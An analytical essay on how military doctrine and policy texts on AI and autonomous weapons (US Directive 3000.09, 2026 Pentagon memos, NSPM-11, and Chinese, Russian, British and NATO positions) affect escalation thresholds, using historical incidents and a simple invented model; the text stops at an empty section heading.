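# How military doctrine on AI and autonomous weapons affects the threshold for escalation

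## What doctrine is and what it means to lower an escalation threshold

Military doctrine is the official guidance on how an armed force intends to fight. Commanders are expected to follow it, but with judgment. Since the early 2010s, governments have also had to write down which weapons may pick their own targets, what software may advise a commander, and when a person must approve an attack. The United States issued its first policy on autonomy in weapons in 2012, and other military powers have since published their own documents.

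Foreign planners also read these texts. One worry is that wording that gives machines more freedom or promises a faster response makes a war easier to start, but the same wording might make a rival more careful. The argument is hard to settle, partly because people mean different things by "doctrine", "autonomous" and "lower the threshold".

### Doctrine and its neighbours

Doctrine is less binding than outsiders tend to assume. Since January 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officers of the US armed forces, have described American joint doctrine as "official advice" and the commander's judgment as "paramount in all situations". Commanders need a good reason to depart from doctrine, but they are not disobeying an order when they do. Its readers are commanders, their staffs and the schools that train them. Foreigners see only some of it, because access to the full catalogue of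 American joint publications requires logging in with a military identity card.

Declaratory policy is what a government publicly tells rivals and allies about when it would use force or a given weapon. In the first Gulf War, for example, Washington warned Saddam Hussein not to use chemical weapons and threatened a response if he did. A leader can go back on such a statement without legal penalty, but doing so damages the leader's reputation.

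Weapons policy governs what a defence ministry may develop and field. The standard American example is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires engineers to design autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive is binding across the department, from the military services to the commands that run operations, but the department can rewrite it, and has done so since issuing the first version in 2012.

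An operational concept is much looser. It describes how a force would like to fight in future, is written for planners, budget officials and industry, and binds nobody until someone turns it into doctrine or a contract. One example is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's plan for linking sensors and weapons across the services. Its official description is "a concept, architecture, and approach", and each service has built its own version. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the plan as a cautionary tale.

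Rules of engagement, by contrast, are orders. The *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a manual for American military lawyers, calls them "the commanders' tools for regulating the use of force". The United States keeps a standing set for its forces, and commanders can issue others for a particular operation. Chris De Cock, a former legal adviser at the EU's military headquarters, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (2024) that the rules are usually set out as a numbered list. Each item authorises, limits or forbids something, such as using deadly force for a stated purpose.

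Rules of engagement must comply with the law, which permits different uses of force in and out of armed conflict. Outside armed conflict, soldiers may use only as much force as a concrete threat makes necessary. In armed conflict, they may attack a declared hostile force whether or not it is threatening them at that moment. De Cock complains that NATO planners use the peacetime wording in war, which leaves soldiers unsure when they may fire first. Switching from one set of rules to the other changes when soldiers start shooting, even if the soldiers, weapons and doctrine stay the same.

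### Escalation and thresholds

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A single missile can therefore be escalation, while a hundred extra air strikes are not if neither side thinks they have changed the war.

Vertical escalation raises the intensity of a conflict, as when Germany brought poison gas to the Western Front in the First World War. Horizontal escalation widens the area of a conflict, as when American forces entered Cambodia during the Vietnam War. North Vietnamese troops had long been using Cambodian territory, but people widely saw the American move as the escalation, even in the United States.

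Escalation also differs by what its author had in mind:

- Deliberate escalation is a choice. Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to strangle the British economy, knowing that neutral states would object, and it drew the United States into the war.
- Inadvertent escalation comes from a deliberate act whose author did not expect the other side to see it as escalatory. In 1995 NATO planners in Bosnia picked cruise missiles for one air-defence target because they suited the job. Nobody had used them in that conflict before, and Serb leaders read them as a major step up.
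- Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended. On 24 August 1940 a few German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the next night, which helped to bring on the Blitz.

Definitions of these terms vary. *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) distinguishes inadvertent from accidental escalation. The glossary that Brookings (2024) published for an unofficial US–Chinese dialogue on military AI covers both with one entry, "unintentional escalation". American experts wrote that glossary, and the Chinese experts in the dialogue keep their own. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better knowledge of what the other side cares about can prevent inadvertent escalation like that in Bosnia, but it would not have helped the lost bombers over London, which needed better navigation.

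An escalation threshold is the point at which a state answers an action with force, or with a higher level of force. Rivals can misjudge where it lies, as the United States did in Korea in the autumn of 1950. As United Nations forces advanced north, Chinese leaders signalled too subtly that they would intervene. Washington dismissed the possibility, and China sent in its army. Historians long assumed that the approach to the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, had triggered the intervention, but later work in Chinese records suggests that China's threshold was the 38th parallel, hundreds of kilometres further south. If scholars with archives can misplace a threshold by that much, a rival's intelligence service will struggle to locate one during a crisis. Sometimes leaders have not decided where their own threshold is. American officials, for example, could not say for certain how they would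 respond to the destruction of their satellites.

### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of military AI usually sort systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person starts or approves the action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody is watching, or nobody could intervene in time.

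An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This definition follows the Pentagon's, though international forums have not agreed on one (Congressional Research Service, 2026). It includes weapons with a human "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can stop the weapon. The Pentagon calls a weapon that attacks only targets an operator has chosen "semi-autonomous", which is roughly what others mean by a human "in the loop".

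Real weapons are hard to sort into these categories. The Israeli Harpy, which has been able to find and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, is arguably an autonomous weapon under the American definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Ukrainian intelligence calls the V2U, a Russian attack drone that appeared in 2025, autonomous, but CSIS considers it only the closest anyone has come to an autonomous weapon.

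The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, is the most instructive case. It can run a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". Yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final call to attack or abort, which puts a human in the loop. The same aircraft could therefore belong in either category, depending partly on its design and partly on a written procedure. An armed force could change that procedure quickly, which is the best reason to think that wording might matter.

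Human approval can also be less specific than it sounds. American policy lets an operator approve a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm that sets off after one formation and arrives to find that the tanks have scattered. The operator approved an attack on the formation, and the policy leaves unclear whether that approval lets the drones hunt for the tanks one by one.

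A decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions but does not itself use force. Some of these systems combine satellite images, radar tracks and intercepted messages into one picture, and others propose targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that criticisms of one kind of military AI often don't apply to another. A common worry about decision support is automation bias, a person's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. This worry doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks without a person making the decision.

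*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) illustrates the contrast. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a long firefight in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in one place, so he authorised fire. It was the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software which compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. He still opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, where so much depends on guessing what a half-seen figure intends.

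The boundary between decision support and autonomous weapons is somewhat disputed. CSIS argues that software that picks targets and sends drones against them is itself an autonomous weapon, even though it runs on a server. It wants the Pentagon to adopt that view in the revision of Directive 3000.09 that the White House ordered in June 2026. This seems right under the existing definition if no person approves the strikes. If a person does approve them, even hurriedly, the software is still decision support.

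### Two meanings of "lower the threshold"

People who warn that a document lowers the threshold for war may mean that the state that wrote it has become more willing to use force, or that a rival believes it has. Either can happen without the other. If a government loosens its rules of engagement in secret, its rivals won't change their behavior. A government can also publish a more aggressive doctrine without changing its orders.

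An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Provocations range from 0 (none) to 10 (an all-out attack), and State A retaliates against any that reach 6. Its rival, State B, wants to push as far as it can without starting a fight, but believes A's threshold is 8. B therefore pushes to 7, and fighting starts.

If A now lowers its line to 4 and B knows, B stops at 3 and there is no fighting. If B does not know, it pushes to 7 and fighting starts, as before. A is readier to use force in both cases, but war is no more likely than it was in either. The fighting was caused by B's mistake about where A's line was. Had B known that the line was at 6, it would have stopped at 5, and A would not have needed to change anything. A could also have prevented the fighting by leaving its line at 6 and persuading B that it was at 4.

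Accidents reveal the danger of a lower line, which so far has looked harmless or even beneficial. Suppose one of B's drones malfunctions and fires on a patrol boat, an event that A's leaders rank at 5. A would only protest if its line were at 6, but would retaliate if it were at 4. Knowing where the line is doesn't help B avoid this, because nobody in B chose to cross it.

Lowering a threshold can therefore either raise or lower the chance of war. Suppose B misjudges A's threshold in 10% of crises when it is at 6, but in only 3% after A lowers it to 4 and announces the change. Suppose also that accidents ranked 6 or worse happen in 2% of crises, independently of what B chooses to do. If accidents ranked 4 or worse happen in 6% of crises, the announced change cuts the overall chance of fighting from about 12% to about 9%. If they happen in 12%, the chance rises to about 15%. Nobody has real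 figures for these rates.

In the model, A retaliates by rule, but real leaders can let an accident pass, and they usually seem to. *Wars Are Not Accidents* points out that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. That is reassuring so long as people decide whether to fire back. It is less reassuring in the case Sacks considers, a naval blockade of unmanned vessels locked in autonomous mode and programmed to attack any foreign craft that comes within a set distance. Sacks judges the standoff most stable when the machines work predictably and the approaching side understands the line, much like the version of the model in which B stops at 3. If the approaching side does not understand the line, it has to guess what will trigger an attack, and if the machines are also unreliable, both sides have to guess.

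In the model, B can also respond only by holding back. A real government that believed its rival had become quicker to shoot might put its forces on alert or strike first.

The wording of doctrine could affect a conflict in several ways, but most research on them concerns the weapons rather than what governments write about them. A state's own commanders and engineers may act on the text. Rivals may read it, correctly or not, and adjust their plans. A promise to respond automatically may make a threat more credible. Written rules may shape what leaders do when someone shoots down a drone, or when a drone opens fire. AI advisers may produce different recommendations when their instructions change. Governments may pledge to keep humans in control, and rivals have to decide whether to believe them.

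## What the main military powers' documents say about machines and the use of force

No major military power has published a rule that a person must approve every shot, or a general permission for machines to start shooting. The wording of their texts is often so loose that officials in the same ministry read it differently. The important points for escalation are who starts the use of force, how much weight the texts give to speed, when a weapon may act by itself, and what cautions they include. The American texts cover these points most fully, and they changed quickly during 2026.

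### Directive 3000.09

The central phrase in American policy on autonomous weapons is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which even specialists have misread. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones at the Pentagon, said the policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* cites his remark as evidence that military leaders often get the policy wrong.

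US policy requires a person to assess the situation and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate by itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The policy calls for "appropriate" human judgment, but the word has no fixed meaning. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on where and how the weapon operates. A US government paper from 2018, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes, added that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon.

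Under the directive, a human starts the use of force by activating the weapon. Launching a missile that hits a ship two minutes later is much like pulling a trigger, but a drone that patrols a strait all day may fire while the officer who launched it is asleep.

The US Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off, and testers must try the weapon against an adversary who is adapting to it.

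The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. If there is an "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole procedure. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver.

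The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from the senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt because an operator has chosen their targets. Supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships are exempt if they attack objects rather than people and are stopping an attack too fast or too large for people to handle. A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and unmanned vessels against objects, and it does not require the attack to be especially fast or large. An American unmanned boat could therefore carry a gun that chooses its own targets under supervision without review by the three senior officials, a situation close to the blockade of unmanned vessels that Sacks imagined.

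The directive's cautions are mostly about malfunction. One of its stated aims is to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", meaning attacks on people or things the commander did not mean to attack. It lists many possible causes, including software errors, jamming, decoys and enemy hacking. However, officials accept some risk. Under the directive, minimising failure does not mean "achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

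This makes the directive a reasonable defence against accidental escalation, but it does much less to prevent inadvertent escalation. Before development, the reviewers must check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to bystanders and has had a preliminary legal review. They don't have to consider how a rival would interpret the weapon's use, so a drone that passed every test, worked perfectly and hit its commander's intended target could still provoke a war.

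The directive excludes some systems, including cyber weapons, mines, unarmed drones and software that is not part of a weapon. The last exclusion has become more important as commanders rely on software to find and rank targets. Just Security points out that AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation do not clearly fit the Pentagon's categories.

American policy does not ban fully autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports, and senior officials have said that the United States might be compelled to build them if its competitors do. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon has fielded an offensive one, but the Pentagon has not directly denied doing so. One project under development, Whiplash, would put weapons on autonomous jet skis.

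### The January 2026 memo

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises for defence contractors. (The administration has also called the Department of Defense the "Department of War" since September 2025.) In the main memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes the line "This transformation is a race".

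The Department of War's memo (2026) is about getting AI into the force, and it left Directive 3000.09 in place. It set up seven flagship projects. One, Swarm Forge, pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting with and against AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to manage battles. The department also told its staff to accept that moving too slowly was riskier than fielding imperfectly aligned systems.

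Most of the memo's urgency concerns adopting software quickly, which does not make a military quicker to shoot. A country could buy software in three months rather than three years and still require a general's signature for every strike. Agent Network is the exception, because tools for managing battles are meant to shorten the time between seeing something and attacking it.

Adopting military AI faster can raise the risk of accidents if it leaves less time for testing, and the Pentagon's written cautions about this are fairly weak. In 2021 it circulated a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review of how the tenets were working for the Government Accountability Office, the watchdog that reports to Congress, told reporters that the memo did not have the force of a department instruction.

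KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample. But the office that helps teach the tenets had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

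The Pentagon has since begun to build a headquarters around unmanned forces. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, and a one-page memo of 30 November scheduled it to start work by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes the command's approved mission, which is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and keep them in the fight "while winning the cost exchange". The mission covers production and cost, while other documents deal with who may fire.

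### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine describes how American forces choose what to attack, from setting a commander's objectives to checking the damage afterwards. The Pentagon approved a new edition in April 2026 without announcing it. The text is unclassified but has not been released, and the only public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg's reporters read the new edition and described it in a June article, which NDTV republished.

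A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from today's "human in the loop" systems, in which "a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The usual term for the second arrangement is "human on the loop".

An officer may fail to act because they hesitate, lose the radio link or are looking at another screen. The attack then stops by default if it needs the officer's approval, but goes ahead if the officer has to intervene to stop it. Hesitation and broken communications are common in crises, so moving from the first arrangement to the second could matter a great deal, even if the officer would make exactly the same decisions when paying attention.

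The lines that Bloomberg quotes do not make clear where in the targeting process AI would take the initiative, because "actions" is a broad word. The process includes pointing a satellite at a road, adding a building to a list, assigning an aircraft and releasing a bomb. Software that points the satellite by itself is unlikely to start a war.

The chapter says the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also predicts that AI will shorten the "sensor to shooter cycle" and increase the tempo of operations. This speed bears directly on escalation because it gives leaders less time to find out what happened before the next strike.

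"May require" is a prediction, though, and does not permit commanders to field a fully autonomous weapon, which would still need approval under Directive 3000.09. The chapter is better evidence of what planners expect to need than of what American forces may do now.

The authors also attach more cautions than the headlines suggested:

- Forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".
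- Relying on AI exclusively raises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", which the document does not supply.
- An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting warns that automation is no replacement for human thinking.
- Commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tool they use.

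The new edition also expands its guidance on reducing civilian harm. The edition came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision had taken several years, and Bloomberg could not tell whether it reflected lessons from the Iran war.

These cautions address wrong targets, unlawful attacks and lazy thinking, not escalation as such. Guidance like this may prevent some accidents, but it contains no instruction for staff officers to slow down because the other side might misunderstand.

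When Bloomberg asked about the text, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". This does not strictly contradict the chapter, since the official was describing the present and the chapter describes the future. The reply is still weaker than it sounds. The first assurance depends on who decides which decisions are "critical". Directive 3000.09 has a category for supervised weapons that select and attack incoming threats by themselves, so the second assurance holds only if the official does not count those as AI. A foreign government comparing the reply with the chapter would learn that the human is in the loop today and that American planners do not expect this to last.

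### NSPM-11 and the revision of the directive

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June, replacing a Biden-era memorandum on AI and national security. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) interprets the new memorandum as a decisive shift from "cautious governance first to speed of adoption first". The sections on buying AI support this interpretation, since they direct agencies to remove barriers to "rapid deployment" and to make the newest commercial models available "without delay". There is less support for it in the memorandum's treatment of weapons. Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, but left the content largely open. The update must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command.

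NSPM-11 contains a good deal about control but does not use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines "controllability" as being able to monitor what a system does and "take corrective action as needed". A weapon with a human on the loop meets that definition, and so might one whose operator can correct it only after it has fired. If the new directive used the memorandum's vocabulary in place of "human judgment", it would lose the idea that a person exercises judgment before force begins. The memorandum does not require that change, and its emphasis on the chain of command, which it defines as a succession of individuals, suggests keeping the idea.

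The memorandum also cancelled its predecessor's "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes a 2024 framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove humans from a president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 has no equivalent sentence, but its planned classified annex may have one.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. This clause addresses a limit set by Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was using on classified networks. The company had refused to allow their use in fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful purposes", and in February Trump ordered agencies to stop using the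 company's products. The dispute was about permission in principle, since the Congressional Research Service knew of no autonomous weapon that ran on Claude or any similar model. To the extent that NSPM-11 succeeds in removing company limits, the government's own texts will be the only written limits on what American forces do with these models.

The deadline for the new directive was 3 September 2026. Just Security reported that the review was still under way in late July, and by early December there was no public sign of a new text. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued a revision without publishing it. Under a law passed in 2023, the secretary must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, even if the revision is unpublished. Until a new version appears, the 2023 wording is the best public guide to American policy.

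The House Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill on the day Trump signed NSPM-11. Like NSPM-11, the bill tells the Pentagon to update the directive. The Senate's version would go further by writing rules on autonomous weapons into law, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes that version's path to final passage as uncertain.

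### China

China has published nothing comparable to Directive 3000.09. In November 2020 the Central Military Commission, which runs the Chinese armed forces, issued a trial outline for joint operations, its highest-level doctrinal document. The text is not public, so outsiders must rely on statements by the government and the Communist Party, papers that Chinese diplomats submit to the United Nations, and articles by officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

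China's official statements are enthusiastic but short on detail. Its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The PLA usually calls this intelligentized warfare, in which AI is central to command, weapons and information. In his October 2022 report to the party congress, Xi Jinping called for faster development of "unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Both statements describe the kind of force China wants without explaining who would decide to fire.

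In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, China called on states to keep weapons under human control and to refrain from seeking absolute military advantage. The paper lists the escalation of conflicts among the dangers and treats the strategic effects of military AI as a problem in themselves, while American texts on autonomy mostly deal with malfunctions and unlawful attacks. The Chinese paper was also a diplomatic document aimed at other governments, and China gives up little by opposing the pursuit of such an advantage if the United States is ahead.

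The details of China's position appear in papers on lethal autonomous weapons that it submitted to UN talks in Geneva in 2018 and 2022. The second divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- It operates without human intervention or control for the entire course of its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
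- It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

Read literally, the definition covers only weapons that have all five characteristics. Hardly any armed force would want such a weapon, and a weapon that kills regardless of target is already unlawful. An off switch would be enough to exempt a weapon. For example, a swarm that hunted tanks for two days without human approval would not count as unacceptable if it obeyed a recall signal.

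An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control. Humans must be able to suspend it at any time, and it must comply with the laws of war. These requirements are stricter than the American directive in one respect, since American policy does not require that humans be able to suspend every autonomous weapon at any time.

Many real weapons would fall into neither of China's two categories, acceptable and unacceptable. For example, a drone that loses its radio link to jamming and goes on to find a target by itself is not acceptable, because its operators can no longer suspend it, but it is not unacceptable either, because it attacks only certain kinds of target. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) notes that drones over Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off the pilot. China's papers don't make clear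 whether it would build such a weapon.

In 2018 Chinese diplomats said they would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, then explained that the ban would not cover developing them. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the PLA, argued in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) that China's narrow definition of these weapons might leave its own programmes untouched while putting pressure on other countries. That seems the most likely reading. China's demand for human control could still be sincere, because the Communist Party insists on controlling the army and so has its own reasons to distrust weapons that act without orders.

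Some articles by PLA officers are much more open to machine decision-making than China's diplomats are, and others are much more doubtful about it. Kania's earlier report *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) describes an article by Chen Hanghui of the army's command college, who speculated that combat would eventually become too fast for the human brain and that people would have to hand most decisions to machines. Other officers expected humans and machines to share the work, with humans in charge. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University later reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). He found that many authors worried about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI that commanders could not trust.

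These articles are better understood as a debate among staff colleges and research institutes, whose members are expected to publish and sometimes to provoke, than as policy. Western commentary often quotes the boldest of them as policy, but Ramos, the former Ranger officer, has also published views on which decisions machines should make, and those are not treated as American doctrine. The articles are evidence that PLA officers take seriously both the handover of decisions to machines and the reasons against it, but not of what Chinese commanders are instructed to do under the 2020 outline.

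### Russia, Britain and NATO

Russia's position is the most permissive of the five. In papers for the Geneva talks since 2019, Russian diplomats have argued that existing law is enough and have opposed a new binding treaty. They accept that humans should control weapons, but they want each state to decide how, and they reject phrases such as "meaningful human control" as political rather than legal. They define a lethal autonomous weapon narrowly, as an unmanned system "other than ordnance" that performs its mission without any operator involvement.

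A strike in July 2026 shows why definitions like this matter. A Russian drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. A *New York Times* investigation, which Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) summarises, found that human operators directed the drone to the station and software then picked the specific target, probably propane tanks.

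The drone was not an autonomous weapon under Russia's definition, because operators took part. It might also be excluded as ordnance, because it destroys itself on impact. It was not unacceptable under China's definition, because humans had intervened for part of the mission. Its status under the American directive is unclear. It was semi-autonomous if choosing the station counted as selecting the target, because the software was then only homing in, but it was autonomous if the operators had chosen only an area to search. All three governments could therefore deny that the strike involved the kind of weapon they had promised to restrict. The degree of autonomy makes little difference to whether the attack was lawful.

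Negotiators made some progress on this problem in September 2026, when states in the Geneva talks agreed on basic elements of a definition.

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The government explained that this could mean supervising a weapon in real time or setting its limits in advance, which makes the phrase about as flexible as the American one. Ministers have also said that Britain has "no intention of developing a fully autonomous weapon", a promise repeated in Computer Weekly's *UK MoD awards more than two dozen contracts for AI targeting systems*. How much this promise rules out also depends on the definition of "autonomous". In 2017, British doctrine reserved the word for systems that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could then do. A House of Lords committee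 urged the government in 2023 to adopt a more practical definition, but the government declined.

In May 2026 the armed forces minister, Al Carns, told the *Financial Times* that Britain must be able to take the human out of the process when necessary, because its adversaries would not accept the same limits. Semafor reported that officials were considering lifting a requirement that humans always choose targets, but the 2022 policy contains no such requirement. Carns's remarks changed what people expected Britain to do, but they did not change the policy. He said his view was consistent with government policy, according to in.gr's Greek account of the interview, *Το αμφιλεγόμενο σχέδιο του βρετανικού στρατού για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), and the policy's text appears to support him.

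British documents mention speed mostly when they discuss procurement. The army's Asgard programme is meant to help forces "rapidly find and strike enemy targets" at longer range. The Ministry of Defence hired 26 companies for it in January 2026. The ministry describes the software as decision support, so a person would still choose whether to attack.

NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, is broader and vaguer than any of these national texts. The allies promised "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These principles cover everything from logistics software to missiles but do not specify who must approve an attack. Each ally keeps its own policy on autonomous weapons.

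### The wording side by side

The rows below compare different kinds of document. A binding American directive is stronger evidence of what a military will do than a paper written for diplomats. China and Russia may also have stricter or looser rules that they have not published.

| Text | Who starts the use of force | Speed | When a weapon may act by itself | Main cautions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
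| US Directive 3000.09 (2023), binding policy | A person decides to use the weapon, which may then choose targets | A reason to exempt some defensive weapons from senior review | After senior approval, with exemptions and a waiver | Testing, limits on time and area, procedures for switching off |
| US AI strategy memo (January 2026), internal direction | Left to the directive | A "race" to adopt AI | Left to the directive | Treats slowness as the greater risk |
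| US joint targeting doctrine (April 2026), official guidance to commanders | A human now; later AI "with human monitoring" | Shorter "sensor to shooter cycle" | Future war "may require" it | Over-reliance on AI; commanders stay responsible |
| NSPM-11 (June 2026), presidential order | The chain of command | "Rapid deployment" of AI | Left to the revised directive | Systems must be reliable and controllable |
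| Chinese UN papers (2018–2022), diplomacy | Humans keep control | No stated aim | If humans can suspend it at any time and it obeys the law | Five-part definition of unacceptable weapons |
| Russian UN papers (from 2019), diplomacy | Each state chooses its form of control | No stated aim | Within existing law | Opposes new binding rules |
| British policy (2022), national policy | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Mainly in procurement plans | If humans supervise it or set its limits in advance | No "fully autonomous" weapons |
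| NATO AI strategy (2021, revised 2024), shared principles | Not specified | Faster adoption of AI | Left to each ally | Human responsibility; ability to switch off |

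## How doctrine wording changes what a state's own forces do

A captain has no time to read doctrine when a missile is coming in. Its wording can affect the captain's response only through people who used it months or years earlier to decide what the ship would carry, how the crew would train and who would have permission to fire.

### From a sentence to a shot

If a navy adds a sentence to its doctrine saying that ships should defeat missile attacks at machine speed, procurement officials can cite it to justify buying guns that select targets automatically, and perhaps crewless boats. At this stage the sentence is easy to ignore, because legislators can refuse the money and admirals can choose destroyers instead. Once the navy owns crewless boats, though, a government that changes its mind can't put an officer aboard just by revising the doctrine.

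Buying autonomous systems too eagerly also carries risks. *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of inadvertent escalation if forces adopt systems that cannot interpret context and whose users don't understand how they fail. One of its examples is using an unmanned vessel for deception in the South China Sea, which may be technically possible but could be destabilising in such heavily militarised waters.

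Training turns the wording of doctrine into habit. A crew that always practises with the gun on automatic will probably leave it on automatic in a crisis, even if the same chapter later advises caution. Instructors and staff officers can also misread the text. Many people inside the Pentagon, for example, wrongly believed that Directive 3000.09 banned autonomous weapons. A former official whose office rewrote the directive in 2023 complains in War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that such myths created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to building them. The myths persisted after the rewrite. This misreading made the force more cautious than the directive's drafters intended.

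Next, somebody must decide whether captains may switch the gun to automatic on their own authority, and lawyers must set out in the rules of engagement when captains may do so. Ministers can override doctrine most easily at this point because they can change orders in hours.

Two incidents in the Persian Gulf show that these orders influence when a ship fires but still leave captains to judge the threat. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The captain had not fired. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains need not wait for the first hit. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew thought they were facing a diving fighter, although their ship's combat system had recorded the aircraft as climbing. The revised rules made this mistake easier to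 make, but they did not dictate it. The captain of another American warship nearby, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft under the same rules and judged that it was no threat.

The last step is acting under time pressure. A missile flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second arrives about 83 seconds after it crosses a horizon 25 kilometres away. If the crew needs 40 seconds to identify it and the gun needs 20 to stop it, the captain has roughly 20 seconds to decide. If the captain must approve the shot, the gun fires only if the captain finds a reason to fire in that time, whereas an automatic gun under the captain's supervision fires unless the captain finds a reason to stop it.

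Leaders usually have more time to decide whether to retaliate, and can then ignore what they have written. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. Four days earlier, President Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the missile site responsible if this happened. When the shootdown came, Kennedy decided to wait.

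### The argument about 1914

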